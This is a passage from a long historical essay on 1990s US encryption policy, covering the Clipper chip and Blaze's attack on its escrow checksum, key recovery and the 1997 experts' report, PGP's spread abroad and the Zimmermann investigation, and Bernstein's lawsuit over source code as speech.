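NIST required the same session key for both directions of a call after a commenter asked for access to both sides of a conversation. The agency noted that with two different keys, investigators would have needed a court order for each party to decrypt both sides. Another commenter pointed out that a unit key, once released, could decrypt everything its chip had ever encrypted or would encrypt in the future. NIST answered that future chips could include technical limits and that, until then, official procedures would have to control the use of the key.

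All of this worked only if the sending device transmitted the field. To enforce this, the designers built the receiving chip so that it would not decrypt anything until it had loaded a valid field for the current session key.

### The argument over escrow

The government first argued that encryption would hinder the police. It had rarely done so while it was expensive and awkward to use, but cheap commercial products were about to change that. Courts authorised 1,154 wiretaps in 1994, and 76 percent of them concerned drugs. The White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) named terrorists and drug dealers among the people who could benefit from encryption. NIST added that exported encryption could thwart foreign intelligence work, which was the NSA's concern.

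Most telephone calls were unencrypted, so the Clipper chip would also have given ordinary callers strong protection against thieves and business rivals, while leaving them as exposed to a lawful wiretap as before. Anyone who trusted the courts and the two agencies would have lost no privacy by buying one.

NIST received comments on the standard from 22 government organisations, 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals. Nearly all the industry and individual comments opposed it. The EFF had collected and forwarded 225 of the comments, so the count partly reflects how well it organised. In a Time/CNN poll of the wider public in early 1994, 80 percent of respondents opposed the chip after hearing it described, and two-thirds thought the privacy of telephone calls was more important than the ability of the police to tap them.

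The civil-liberties objection was partly about procedure. The administration announced a broad review of encryption policy on the same day as the chip, and EFF (1993) complained that the administration had already settled one critical question before the public could comment. Ten industry organisations and 199 individuals told NIST that the system might infringe individual rights, and some of them doubted that the government could act as an independent escrow agent. The Attorney General eventually chose NIST and a division of the Treasury as the escrow agents, both part of the executive branch that would be requesting the keys.

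The secret cipher drew almost as many complaints. NIST replied that Skipjack had no trap doors or known weaknesses and that the government used it for its own communications. Commenters could not check this. The NSA published the cipher on 24 June 1998, according to Crypto Museum, and nobody has since found a back door in it. Two hundred individuals and five industry organisations feared that the voluntary chip would lead to a ban on other encryption. NIST replied that the administration had promised not to propose such a law.

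Manufacturers also had commercial worries. Encryption was moving into software, where it cost almost nothing, but Clipper put it back into hardware that customers had to buy. Eight industry organisations told NIST that the standard would hurt American companies in foreign markets. A German manufacturer, for example, had little reason to pay extra for a telephone whose keys were held by two American agencies, especially if it competed with American firms. NIST could only respond that companies remained free to make other products, subject to existing export controls, and that foreign sales would depend on several factors, including other countries' import rules.

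### Blaze's forged field

In early 1994 Blaze set out to test how the chips enforced escrow. The NSA had lent him prototype laptop cards containing a related chip with the same access field, and had agreed that he could publish whatever he found. He wrote programs that sent the cards altered fields and recorded which ones they accepted.

Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, reasoned that the receiving chip cannot check most of the field. It doesn't have the sender's unit key, so it cannot verify that the 80-bit portion contains the session key. It can verify only the checksum, which depends on the session key, a random starting value for the encryption, and the rest of the field. A field from an earlier call therefore fails the check, as does a genuine field with one bit changed.

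But a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values. If a sender fills the 128-bit field at random, the receiving chip will decrypt it with the family key and compare 16 of the resulting random bits with the checksum it expects. They will match about once in 65,536 tries. The sender's own card tests fields in the same way, so he can keep guessing until it accepts one and send only that. The two parties can then talk using full-strength Skipjack, and an investigator who decrypts the field will find a meaningless serial number and a meaningless key.

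Each test took about 38 milliseconds on Blaze's equipment, so the average search took about 42 minutes. Sixty cards would have needed less than 45 seconds. He built a file-encryption program that used the method, and apart from the delay it worked like a compliant version. The other party needed no special software and would not have noticed anything. That January, Ken Shirriff had suggested in an online discussion that the checksum might be vulnerable to this kind of guessing.

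Blaze also found a quicker method for two people who both wanted to avoid escrow. The receiver's chip accepts a field it generated itself, so the sender can leave the field out and the receiver can supply one. The new field comes with the wrong starting value, but in some common ways of using a cipher this spoils only the first block of the message, so the sender puts a dummy block there and the receiver discards it.

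Blaze stressed that his attack did not let anyone read another person's messages. He also stressed that 42 minutes was far too long to wait for a telephone call to connect, though it might be tolerable for email or stored files. Telephone calls were perhaps the government's richest source of wiretap evidence. Blaze had tested prototypes, and he understood that the NSA planned to make the final cards more resistant to the attack.

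The obvious fix was a longer checksum. With 32 bits, the same search on one card would have taken about five years. But the 128-bit field had no spare room, and enlarging it would have required re-engineering much of the system. To make room, Blaze suggested sending only 64 bits of the session key and letting investigators search for the other 16. Designers could also have made the chip shut down after too many invalid fields, but then anyone able to inject noise into the line could have disabled someone else's phone.

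The New York Times reported Blaze's discovery on its front page. NIST replied in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, dated 2 June 1994, that government researchers had known the access feature could be defeated by someone willing to take the trouble. It added that anyone who wanted to avoid the feature would more likely buy a device without escrow or encrypt the message a second time with something else. This was a fair defence of the checksum, but it was also close to what 20 individuals had told NIST a year earlier, that people breaking the law were unlikely to use the standard.

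### Few customers

AT&T was the only company that built a full product around the escrow system. Its telephone boxes cost over $1,000 each, and the government was the only major customer. Most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for more than ten years, as Blaze recounts in *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, his notes to a photograph of one. Clipper was defunct by 1996.

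NIST had estimated that the escrow system would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. If the planned 9,000 telephones had been the only devices using it, running it would have cost nearly $1,800 a year per telephone, but the officials who made the estimate expected far wider use.

Blaze thinks his paper may have hastened Clipper's end, but that escrow would have failed anyway, mainly because of the cost of the hardware and the danger of keeping everybody's keys in a database. The sales support his view, and the NIST consultation had shown the industry's hostility months before the checksum problem became public.

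### From escrow to key recovery

The government then tried to meet these objections. In August 1993, NIST invited software companies to help find a way to do escrow without special hardware, which was difficult because users can alter software. At a later workshop with industry, NIST put private escrow agents on the agenda because some people did not want the government holding their keys. In 1995 the administration offered to let companies export software with keys of up to 64 bits if approved private agents held copies. Police who could obtain the key did not need a limit on its length. The government probably kept a limit because the NSA still wanted to be able to search for keys without asking an agent.

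By 1996 officials were using a broader term, "key recovery", for any built-in way for someone other than the user to obtain the key. Key recovery became a condition for exporting 56-bit products. Many recovery systems needed no database of unit keys. The program encrypted each session key with a recovery agent's public key and attached the result to the message, so the agent could later decrypt the session key with the matching private key. Lotus had done this with 24 bits of each Notes key, with the NSA as the agent.

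This was cheaper than Clipper and worked with published ciphers. But like the Lotus scheme, it made the security of every customer's messages depend on keeping one private key secret, whereas a thief who broke into the Clipper agencies would have needed a separate key for each device.

### The experts' report of 1997

In January 1997 a group of cryptographers and security specialists met at Sun Microsystems to study what key recovery systems would require. The resulting report, *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997), appeared that May with eleven authors, including Blaze, Diffie, Rivest and Gilmore. It examines what would follow from meeting the government's stated requirements and does not assess any particular product.

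The officials wanted access to telephone calls, web sessions and stored files without the user's knowledge, within two hours of a request, at any time of day. They also wanted recovery features in most of the encryption people used. Businesses wanted only spare keys for stored data, because a company that loses the key to its archive loses the archive. Nobody needs a spare key for a telephone call, because if a session key fails, the two ends can agree on another.

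Secrecy also removed a safeguard. An employee whose manager opens their files will usually find out and can complain. The government's version required an agent so remote from users that they would never learn of the request. Abelson and colleagues called the key owner's vigilance the first line of defence against misuse.

They also objected that recovery would undo forward secrecy, a protection that well-designed systems could give. Two telephones can create a key for one call and destroy it afterwards, so that nobody can then decrypt a recording of the call, even by stealing the telephones or bribing their owners. Recovery works only if something that can unlock the call still exists, and a thief or a corrupt employee can look for it.

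Much of the report concerned scale. There were already more than 800 encryption products worldwide and over 17,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States alone. The report projected about 100 million internet users by 2000, and hundreds of billions of session keys that someone might request. Within two hours of receiving a request, an agent would have to confirm that the police officer was genuine, that the court order was valid and still in force, and that the key belonged to the right person, then send the key securely and record the transaction. A forged request would succeed if just one agent made a mistake. If officers proved their identity with digital signatures, a thief who stole an officer's signing key could request other people's keys.

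The burden would fall on everyone who used encryption, including the many people whose messages no investigator would ever want. They would pay for agents with trained staff on duty around the clock, wait longer for new products, and have to keep track of an agent that might go bankrupt or be sold to a competitor while still able to open their old files. Splitting keys between agents, as Clipper had done, would reduce the danger of theft but at least double the agents' costs. The total cost was estimated, without a calculation, at "potentially many billions of dollars".

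In the second edition of *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, & Trusted Third Party Encryption* (1998), Abelson, Anderson and colleagues said that nobody had published a substantive technical reply to the report. Some critics had wrongly accused them of assuming one giant central database. Others pointed out that companies were already building key recovery products, but Abelson and colleagues answered that these served narrow purposes and that none had shown it could work at the scale the government wanted. The companies included members of the Key Recovery Alliance, a group of about 30 firms that disbanded in 1999, according to Living Internet's *Encryption Key Recovery Systems*.

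The government's answer to security concerns dated from the Clipper consultation, when NIST wrote that investigators would obtain keys only with lawful authority and that strict procedures would protect the key components. This was a reasonable promise for two federal agencies and one type of chip, but it is hard to see how anyone could have made it for thousands of private agents in many countries. The export rules tested whether agents could produce a key when police asked for it. According to Abelson and colleagues, the rules did not address the harder problem of stopping everyone else from getting one.

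The paper's critics also argued that the benefits of key recovery outweighed its costs. The paper took no position on this because it covered only the costs. Some evidence about the benefits came later. Blaze noted in a 2011 paper that investigators encountered encryption in six of the 3,194 wiretaps American courts authorised in 2010, and that it never prevented them from getting the evidence. He thought police had learned to take the message from a suspect's computer, before encryption or after decryption. The figures don't count wiretaps that police never requested because they expected encryption, and they don't cover the NSA's foreign targets.

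### Escrow and control over supply

Before they announced Clipper, officials knew that a voluntary system would not reach the people they most wanted to overhear. In February 1993 the FBI sent the National Security Council a briefing document with a covering letter, *Encryption* (FBI, 1993). EPIC, a privacy group that obtained the papers under the Freedom of Information Act, reported that the FBI, the NSA and the Justice Department had concluded that technical solutions "will only work if they are incorporated into *all* encryption products". In the next sentence, which McCullagh (1997) circulated, the agencies called for legislation to make government-approved encryption compulsory. Gilmore's *A bit more on Clipper from FOIA* (1993) quotes a Defense Department memorandum he obtained from about the time of the announcement, which describes a proposal that encryption with a trapdoor be "made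 available and required".

The public promise not to legislate therefore removed the part of the plan that its designers thought necessary. They were right that the plan needed it, because a wiretapper gains nothing from a suspect's escrowed telephone if the suspect makes his important calls on another one. Abelson and colleagues likewise argued that key recovery helps the police only if it covers most encrypted messages, whether or not users want it.

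Without a law, the government had to influence what people could buy. It managed this once, with AT&T's telephone, because one company made the product and wanted the government as a customer. A promised order was enough to take the DES model off the market. No order could have been large enough to persuade every software company, so officials relied on export licences, which Blaze calls their main leverage. A company that sold the same program at home and abroad had a reason to include key recovery in every copy.

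That leverage depended on foreign customers having no other suppliers. An American company that added key recovery to win an export licence would be competing with foreign firms that did not have to add it unless their own governments required it. Washington tried to persuade other countries to adopt similar policies. But the guidelines adopted in 1997 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, said only that national policies "may allow" lawful access to keys, according to a summary by W3C, the web's standards body.

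Export licences also could not affect people inside the United States who wanted encryption without escrow. They could legally buy it from any company willing to sell it, and since 1991 they had been able to get it free over the internet.

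## How PGP left the United States

In June 1991, Phil Zimmermann, a software consultant in Boulder, Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. He did so without a company's backing or an export licence. By the mid-1990s, PGP was the usual way to encrypt email worldwide.

### A program finished in a hurry

Zimmermann was also a peace campaigner, and according to O'Reilly's *PGP and Crypto History*, his campaigning delayed most of the programming for years. He also needed to learn how to do fast arithmetic with very large numbers on a small computer. In November 1986 Charlie Merritt, who had already made RSA run on an early home computer, spent a week in Boulder teaching him.

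Jim Bidzos of RSA Data Security came to Boulder as well, hoping to hire both men for a contract that turned out to be for the Navy. He left a copy of MailSafe, his company's encryption program. Garfinkel's *My Secret Life with Phil Zimmermann* reports that Bidzos later claimed that PGP took all its ideas from MailSafe, and that Zimmermann said he had lost the disk and never run it.

Early in 1991 the Senate took up S. 266, a counter-terrorism bill. One sentence in it, reprinted in EFF's *Senate Bill 266*, stated that makers of communications equipment should ensure that their systems "permit the government to obtain the plain text contents" of messages when authorised by law. The sentence expressed only the "sense of Congress" and would not have been binding, but many readers took it as a ban on encryption that the FBI could not break, and Zimmermann expected a binding law to follow. He wanted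 strong encryption in wide use before Congress could outlaw it, and he missed five mortgage payments while finishing PGP.

A week before the release, Zimmermann learned of PEM, a planned standard for private email that several large companies supported. He expected it to crush PGP and briefly thought of giving up. But PEM encrypted messages with 56-bit DES, which he considered weak, and anyone who intercepted a message could see who had signed it. PGP hid the signature inside the encrypted part.

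According to Zimmermann's *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (2001), he sent PGP 1.0 to two friends on 5 June 1991. Allan Hoeltje posted it on Peacenet, an internet service for political activists. Kelly Goen uploaded it to dial-up bulletin boards around the country and to a Usenet newsgroup for sharing programs. Usenet was a worldwide discussion system in which each server passed copies of new messages to its neighbours.

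At Zimmermann's request, Goen marked the Usenet message "US only". Zimmermann had never posted to a newsgroup and thought the tag controlled where the message went, but it was only advisory and had little effect. Servers copied the program across borders like any other post, and people in London and Moscow soon had it. By the time the government could have objected, nobody could have recalled the copies.

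### How the program works

Like a web browser, PGP uses RSA only to send the key for a faster cipher. The version that Zimmermann described in 1994 handled a message as follows:

1. The sender's program calculates a short fingerprint of the message with a published function called MD5 and encrypts the fingerprint with the sender's private key. The result is a digital signature.
2. It compresses the message and signature. Compression has to come before encryption because it depends on repeated patterns, and a good cipher leaves none.
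3. It creates a random 128-bit key for this message alone and encrypts the compressed text with it, using a shared-key cipher called IDEA.
4. It encrypts the message key with the recipient's public RSA key and attaches it.
5. The recipient's program recovers the message key with the private key, decrypts and expands the text, and checks the signature with the sender's public key.

The mathematics in step 4 is short enough to do by hand with small numbers. A recipient chooses two primes, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, together with the number 3. To send her the number 4, someone raises it to the third power, which gives 64, and sends the remainder after division by 33, which is 31. The recipient raises 31 to the power of her private key, 7, and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4. The 7 works because 3 times 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20, and 20 is (3 −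 1) times (11 − 1). To find the 7, an eavesdropper has to split 33 into 3 and 11. This is easy for 33, but nobody in 1991 could do it for a product of 300 digits.

All of this had been published, and the *pgp-faq*, a guide for PGP users, maintained that any competent programmer could have turned the articles into a working program. Zimmermann's experience largely supports that claim, but a working program was not necessarily secure. PGP 1.0 encrypted the bulk of each message with Bass-O-Matic, a cipher Zimmermann had invented, which turned out to be insecure. An attacker could break the cipher without breaking the mathematics that protected the key.

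Zimmermann had published the source code, so other programmers could find the weak part and replace it. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2021) recalls Robert Morris, a retired NSA scientist, telling him in 2004 that the agency had worried less about the program than about its source code, which would teach many people how to write such software themselves. This account is secondhand, but it is consistent with what happened next.

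### The patent and the foreign versions

From the autumn of 1991, Zimmermann worked with volunteers in several countries on a second version of PGP. They replaced its cipher, Bass-O-Matic, with the Swiss cipher IDEA, improved the compression and translated the program into about ten languages. PGP 2.0 appeared in September 1992 for PCs, Unix machines and home computers such as the Amiga. According to Wired's *Pretty Good Privacy Gets Pretty Legal* (1994), the team released it in the Netherlands. Americans could lawfully copy it from there because the United States did not restrict imports of encryption.

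PGP 2.0 also gave senders a way to check that a published key belonged to the person named on it, which public-key cryptography alone does not provide. Without such a check, an impostor could publish a key in someone else's name and read mail meant for that person. PGP let users sign the keys of people they knew, so a stranger could rely on a signature from a common acquaintance instead of a central authority.

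By November 1994 very little of Zimmermann's original code remained, apart from the arithmetic routines he had written after Merritt's visit. Zimmermann thanked Peter Gutmann, Branko Lankester and other contributors by name in *Author's preface to the book* (1995), but left out Hal Finney, the cypherpunk who later set the Netscape challenge. He explained afterwards that naming Finney, who lived in the United States, would not have been safe.

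Until 1994, RSA's patent was a greater obstacle to Americans than the export rules. MIT owned it and had licensed it exclusively to RSA Data Security. Zimmermann had asked Bidzos for a free licence, but Bidzos refused because he was selling licences to other companies. After the release, Bidzos called Zimmermann "an intellectual property thief" and pressed universities and online services such as CompuServe to remove the program. Zimmermann then signed an agreement to stop distributing it in return for Bidzos's promise not to sue. The patent was valid only in the United States, so Bidzos could not use it against copies on servers in Europe and Australia. Americans who used PGP at home therefore broke no export rules but risked a patent suit. Europeans did not run that risk, although Americans were not allowed to send them the program.

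Bidzos accidentally ended this impasse. In March 1994 his company released a new version of RSAREF, a free toolkit of RSA routines that it had written for PEM and licensed for non-commercial use. Two MIT officials, Jeffrey Schiller and James Bruce, saw that the licence would also cover PGP if the program used those routines. Zimmermann took the current European version of PGP and replaced his own RSA code with RSAREF.

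MIT announced the result as PGP 2.5 in May 1994. Bidzos objected that it could exchange messages with older, unlicensed copies, and two weeks later MIT switched to version 2.6. From 1 September, version 2.6 produced messages that the older copies could not read. Foreign programmers soon adapted their own versions, and users had to choose among several editions that differed mainly in which laws they satisfied.

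MIT could give PGP to Americans but not to foreigners, so it asked downloaders about their nationality and later blocked requests to its web page from abroad. The block could reject foreign addresses, but MIT could not tell whether someone at an American address had answered honestly or what they did with the file afterwards. Version 2.6 reached Europe quickly. When version 5.0 came out in 1997, The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* found that a server in the Netherlands already had the MIT copy.

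### The Customs investigation

Reason's *Code Blues* (1994) reported that Customs Service agents visited Zimmermann in February 1993 to ask how PGP had left the country. That September, William Keane, a federal prosecutor in San Jose, subpoenaed ViaCrypt, which had a patent licence and was about to sell a commercial edition of PGP. He demanded every record, including computer data, "involving international distribution" of the software, according to *PGP Customs investigation subpoena* (1993).

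Exporting a listed item without a licence was a felony, punishable by up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Prosecutors would have had to prove that Zimmermann exported PGP or conspired with someone who did. Philip Dubois, his lead lawyer, wrote in letters later published as *Dubois' correspondence* that Zimmermann had not uploaded the program himself, and that the government would be trying "to establish for the first time" that posting something on the internet was an export.

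Goen had sent the program to American machines. Other people's servers then carried it abroad automatically, or foreigners downloaded it, so it was hard to argue that he or Zimmermann had sent it out of the country. The arms rules also counted disclosure to a foreigner as an export, but only for technical data. Officials had classified encryption programs as arms, like rifles, rather than as technical data, which made it harder to use the definition that best fitted a public posting.

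The law also punished only wilful violations, and the "US only" tag was evidence that Zimmermann had tried to keep the program in the United States. Dubois said that his client had meant PGP for American citizens. In 2021 Zimmermann said that he had wanted PGP to spread all over the world, especially to people who needed protection from their own governments, but that saying so during the investigation would have helped the prosecutor prove intent. His account suggests that the government had better grounds for its suspicion about his wishes than for its theory of the offence, though it does not show that he lied about the tag, which he believed would work.

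The investigation went on for three years without a charge. In November 1994 Customs officers detained Zimmermann at Dulles airport, near Washington, as he came back from a speaking tour in Europe. According to the *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, which he wrote for another person's lawsuit, they questioned him about the case without a lawyer, although he repeatedly asked for one. Dubois added that the officers told Zimmermann he would get the same treatment every time he returned. Investigators also looked at a second person, whose name the defence lawyers kept secret.

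On 11 January 1996 Keane told Dubois that the government would not prosecute Zimmermann for the Usenet posting. The US Attorney's office declined to give reasons. Dubois (1996), in *News Release*, suggested that Zimmermann might not have broken the law, or that the government might have feared a ruling that posting a program on an American site was not an export, or even that the export law was unconstitutional. These are a defence lawyer's guesses, but the government did have something to lose in court. As long as no court had ruled, the threat of prosecution still discouraged people from posting encryption, and a single defeat would have removed that threat.

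After the decision, Keane told the Wall Street Journal, "I caution people against concluding the Internet is now free for export," a remark that McCullagh passed on to the cypherpunks. Dubois gave the same warning. When the Commerce Department took over encryption at the end of that year, its rules closed the gap that had made the case so hard to bring. They defined export to include putting encryption software on a bulletin board or website that people abroad could reach, unless whoever posted it took adequate precautions against unauthorised transfer. BIS, which runs the department's export controls today, still uses that wording.

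The investigation probably helped PGP spread. Zimmermann thought press coverage and a "forbidden" reputation had made the program more popular. Several lawyers worked on his defence largely without pay, and supporters around the world contributed to a defence fund. A less well-known programmer might have found three years under investigation harder to bear, and other programmers could see what Zimmermann had gone through for releasing a free program.

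### Twelve volumes on paper

Zimmermann had meanwhile found a way to test the rules openly, by publishing PGP's source code as a book. The State Department had already allowed the export of another book with encryption source code, Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*. Zimmermann reasoned that banning the export of a book anyone could find in a library would be politically awkward. MIT Press agreed to print the complete PGP source code in a typeface that a scanner could read, so that a buyer could turn the pages back into a program.

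In January 1995 the publisher asked the State Department to confirm that the arms rules did not cover the book. It later wrote again to say it would publish unless it received an answer within ten days. No answer came, and the book went on sale in March for $55. Zimmermann heard informally that the State Department, the Commerce Department and the NSA could not agree. Officials had treated printed code as exportable while refusing to release nearly the same code on a floppy disk, and a court was by then considering that distinction.

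According to Hortmann (1995), in *new source of PGP sourcecode*, international booksellers ignored a warning in the foreword that the book of PGP source code might not be exportable. Michael Hortmann, a mathematician at the University of Bremen, had his students scan a copy. He planned to keep the page images and every intermediate file to prove that his version came from the book and not from an illegal download.

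The Commerce Department's rules of December 1996 did not restrict encryption source code on paper, including in books. The Bureau of Export Administration (2001), the department's licensing office, kept that exemption in later editions of the rules. The same code in electronic form remained controlled.

In June 1997, Zimmermann's company published the source code of PGP 5.0 in 12 volumes totaling more than 6,000 pages. Ståle Schumacher, who ran PGP's international website from the University of Oslo, and a few other activists bought a set and took it to Norway. Schumacher said that Zimmermann and his company had "no part in this", but the company had chosen a format meant for scanning. Each line also had a checksum, a short code calculated from the line's contents. A proofreader's computer could recalculate the code and flag any line that did not match.

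The organisers scanned the pages, ran text-recognition software over the images, and then looked for proofreaders outside the United States. According to a message by Green (1997), who supported the project, each volunteer received 100 pages and needed a computer that could check the codes, but no scanner.

The text-recognition software expected ordinary prose and read code badly. It turned "cfb" into "cib" and sometimes misread the checksums, which made correct lines look faulty. Spaces were a constant problem because a printed page does not show how many of them follow a tab. *Text Formatting in Literary Works* (Antonomasia, 1997), written by one of the proofreaders, estimates that about 30 percent of the effort went on the programmers' comments, which the computer ignores. At one point volunteers had to correct pages without the paper originals because somebody had mislaid them.

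They finished in August at a computer festival in the Netherlands. For about two days, up to 20 people worked in tents on the last unscanned and broken pages, and someone uploaded the result at about three in the morning. By the project's own account, quoted in Financial Cryptography's *Historical copy of PGP 5.0i for sale* (2008), more than 70 people from all over Europe had worked for over 1,000 hours, which is about ten minutes a page.

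The next version, PGP 5.5, took far less work. Schumacher and Teun Nijssen, of Tilburg University, processed it by themselves between Christmas 1997 and 5 January. In a reply that Camphausen (1998) circulated as *Surprisingly fast PGP5.5(i) scanning and proofreading*, Nijssen estimated that they spent roughly 100 hours on 5,000 corrected pages. Their scanner had an automatic page feeder, and the books now used clearer type with visible marks for tabs and extra spaces. A new repair program corrected many errors automatically. One section of 217 pages had been "the true horror" of version 5.0. This time they rescanned every page with an error until only six pages needed correction by hand. Nijssen thought that someone at the company had tested the scanning before printing.

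| Version | Pages | People | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGP 5.0, summer 1997 | Over 6,000 | More than 70 | Over 1,000 |
| PGP 5.5, winter 1997–98 | 5,000 corrected | 2 | About 100 |

The Dutch server already had a copy of PGP, but the volunteers wanted one that had been exported legally. A university could host their version without handling an illegal export, and the archive in Oslo soon had mirrors in 14 other countries. The licence from Pretty Good Privacy, Inc.'s *PGP International Freeware, Version 5.0 (Source Code Version)* (1997) covered only code taken from the printed books. It also required foreigners who sent in improvements to declare that no employee had given them technical help, since such help could itself have broken the export rules.

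The lawful route took at most about half a year of one person's working time, spread over 70 volunteers, and the unlawful route took almost none. Neither figure includes the time spent writing the program. The rules did not stop anyone abroad who knew about PGP and wanted it from getting it.

### Who used it

Most people did not want PGP enough to learn how it worked. It could protect a conversation only if both people used it, so someone who wanted to write privately to a friend first had to persuade the friend to install it and create a pair of keys. She then had to get the friend's public key, make sure it was genuine, and protect her own private key with a passphrase. If she forgot the passphrase, she could no longer read her old encrypted mail.

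James Donald, who had written his own encryption program, described the result in a comment under the 2008 article. The cypherpunks had produced many tools, he wrote, "only to realize that no one wanted cryptographic tools". In his view, people wanted programs that did an ordinary job and happened to be secure, without having to think about keys. He was one disappointed programmer, but later experience supports his view. The Conversation's *A brief history of GnuPG* (2017) describes GnuPG, PGP's free successor, as software that most people have never heard of.

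People who took the trouble to use PGP often had good reasons. Amnesty International used it, and human rights workers in Guatemala and Burma used it to protect witnesses. In October 1993, on the day Russian forces shelled the parliament in Moscow, a man in Latvia wrote to Zimmermann that PGP was "widespread from Baltic to Far East". Zimmermann also credits PGP with helping 8,000 civilians escape during the Kosovo conflict, though this is hard to check. Journalists and lawyers later relied on GnuPG in the same way.

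The NSA could not read a PGP message unless it stole a key or found a flaw, and some of those messages surely mattered. But the agency's system for sorting the world's traffic would have suffered only if a few percent of that traffic had become unreadable, and PGP's share was far smaller. An anonymous upload could put strong encryption on any foreigner's computer, but it could not make that encryption the default in products from Netscape, Microsoft or Lotus, which had offices, shareholders and export licences to lose. In 1997 a shopper in Oslo could have PGP, with its 128-bit message keys, on his computer, and Netscape's international browser would still encrypt his card number with a 40-bit key.

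## Bernstein and the other lawsuits over source code

Prosecutors closed the PGP investigation without asking a court whether the government could require a licence to publish a program. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, had sued over that question almost a year earlier.

### One cipher in three legal categories

Bernstein wrote his cipher, Snuffle, partly as a comment on the arms rules. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number, and with a one-way hash function it is impractical to work back from the number to the file. Judge Betty Fletcher (1999) explained in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* that the State Department controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which programmers use for jobs such as checking that a file is unaltered. Bernstein thought the distinction absurd, because anyone could build a cipher around a hash function. If two people feed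 the same secret key into the same function, they get the same unpredictable numbers and can use them to scramble and unscramble a message one character at a time. Snuffle showed how to do this in fewer than four printed pages of source code. The code left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone supplied one.

On 30 June 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether the arms rules covered Snuffle. He sent an academic paper and two short C programs, one to encrypt and one to decrypt. The department answered on 20 August that the programs were a defense article and needed an arms licence, though a finished commercial product containing Snuffle might not need one. He would also have had to register as an arms dealer, according to EFF, which supported his lawsuit.

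Bernstein couldn't tell whether this answer covered the paper. After months of argument by letter, he resubmitted everything as separate items in July 1993, along with English instructions for using Snuffle and for programming a computer to run it. The programming instructions were an almost word-for-word English translation of the source code. On 5 October the department classified all of it, including the paper, as defense articles.

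Bernstein sued on 21 February 1995. His lawyers had to ask the court to seal the copies of Snuffle attached to the complaint, because the arms export rules forbade them to distribute the code. In June the State Department wrote that its earlier rulings had covered only the programs.

| Item | Status in October 1993 | Status from June 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Academic paper | Defense article | Not controlled |
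| English instructions | Defense article | Technical data |
| C source code | Defense article | Defense article |

Judge Marilyn Patel called it "disquieting" that officials had apparently treated the paper as a weapon for nearly two years and changed their minds only after the lawsuit began. The department explained in 1996 that, under its new position, Bernstein could publish the instructions or teach from them, but would need a licence if he meant them to help a foreigner operate encryption software. He needed a licence for the same steps written in C, whatever he intended.

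### The ruling that source code is speech

The government asked Patel to dismiss the case, arguing that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the Munitions List and that exporting a program was conduct rather than speech, so the First Amendment did not protect it. She refused on 15 April 1996. She held that Congress had barred her from deciding whether Snuffle belonged on the list, but not from deciding whether the list violated the Constitution.

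The government based its conduct argument on flag-burning cases, in which courts ask whether the person intended to convey a message and whether an audience would have understood it. Patel replied that courts apply this test only when nobody has used words. Bernstein had written his ideas down in a language, and she found no meaningful difference between a high-level computer language and German or French. Copyright law also supported her view, since it protects programs as literary works.

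The government's better argument was that an English description of a cipher informs a reader, while source code lets him encrypt. Patel answered that recipes and do-it-yourself manuals are also purely functional and are still speech, as is the music punched into a player-piano roll, even though it instructs only the piano. She wrote that under the government's theory, language would lose its protection once it let people do something, such as play music or make lasagne.

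Her comparison with recipes is imperfect because a cook has to read a recipe to use it, but someone can convert source code into a running program without understanding it. Later judges disagreed mainly about how much this difference matters.

Patel's ruling held little more than that source code was speech and that Bernstein's claims were serious enough to go forward. His lawyers already had useful evidence for the next stage. They had used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain memoranda in which the Justice Department's own constitutional lawyers warned, from 1978 onwards, that the arms rules on technical data reached too far into protected speech.

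### Permission before publication

A prior restraint is a rule that requires official permission before something may be published. American courts are more suspicious of these rules than of punishment after publication. An author prosecuted for publishing gets a trial before she is punished, whereas a licensing official can silence her immediately by refusing a licence. The official can also favour some speakers over others without anyone noticing, and authors may censor themselves to stay on good terms with the licensing office.

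Courts do allow some licensing of speech if the rules limit the official. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court set out three safeguards:

1. The licensing office must decide within a short, fixed time.
2. An applicant must be able to get a prompt decision from a court.
3. The office must go to court to stop the publication, and must prove its case there.

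In December 1996 Patel ruled that the arms licensing scheme for encryption software had none of these safeguards. It set no deadline for a decision, Congress had barred courts from reviewing the list, and the government did not have to justify a refusal to a judge.

Patel left ITAR standing as a whole, holding that it was not too broad and that its definition of "export" was clear enough, so the State Department could go on licensing tanks and missiles. The technical-data rules also survived because an earlier appeals court decision had upheld them, but officials could no longer enforce them for encryption. She rejected Bernstein's argument that encryption deserved protection because it keeps conversations private; in her view, the First Amendment protected Snuffle as a piece of writing.

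By then encryption had left ITAR anyway. In November, three weeks before the ruling, President Clinton had announced that the Commerce Department would take over encryption exports, and its rules came out on 30 December. Bernstein's lawyers later described these rules as a response to the ruling. In a 2002 brief, *Defs.' Opposition to Pls' Motion for Summary Judgment*, government lawyers pointed to the dates and said the new rules had kept largely the same licensing policy. Clinton's announcement was too early to be a response to the December ruling, although it came seven months after Patel had held that source code was speech.

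Bernstein was about to teach a course on cryptography at the University of Illinois at Chicago. In January 1997 the government agreed not to act against him for teaching it, for giving his students software, or for running a website accessible only from the university's network. The two sides amended the agreement in March to include a student dormitory's network.

Bernstein added the Commerce Department to his lawsuit, and on 25 August 1997 Patel found that the new rules had the same defects as the old ones. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, she ordered the government not to enforce them against Bernstein or anyone else who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program. On 9 September she suspended most of this order until the appeal was over, which left Bernstein free to post Snuffle and its updates but no other program.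 At the government's request, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the rest on 22 September without giving reasons.

### The Ninth Circuit panel

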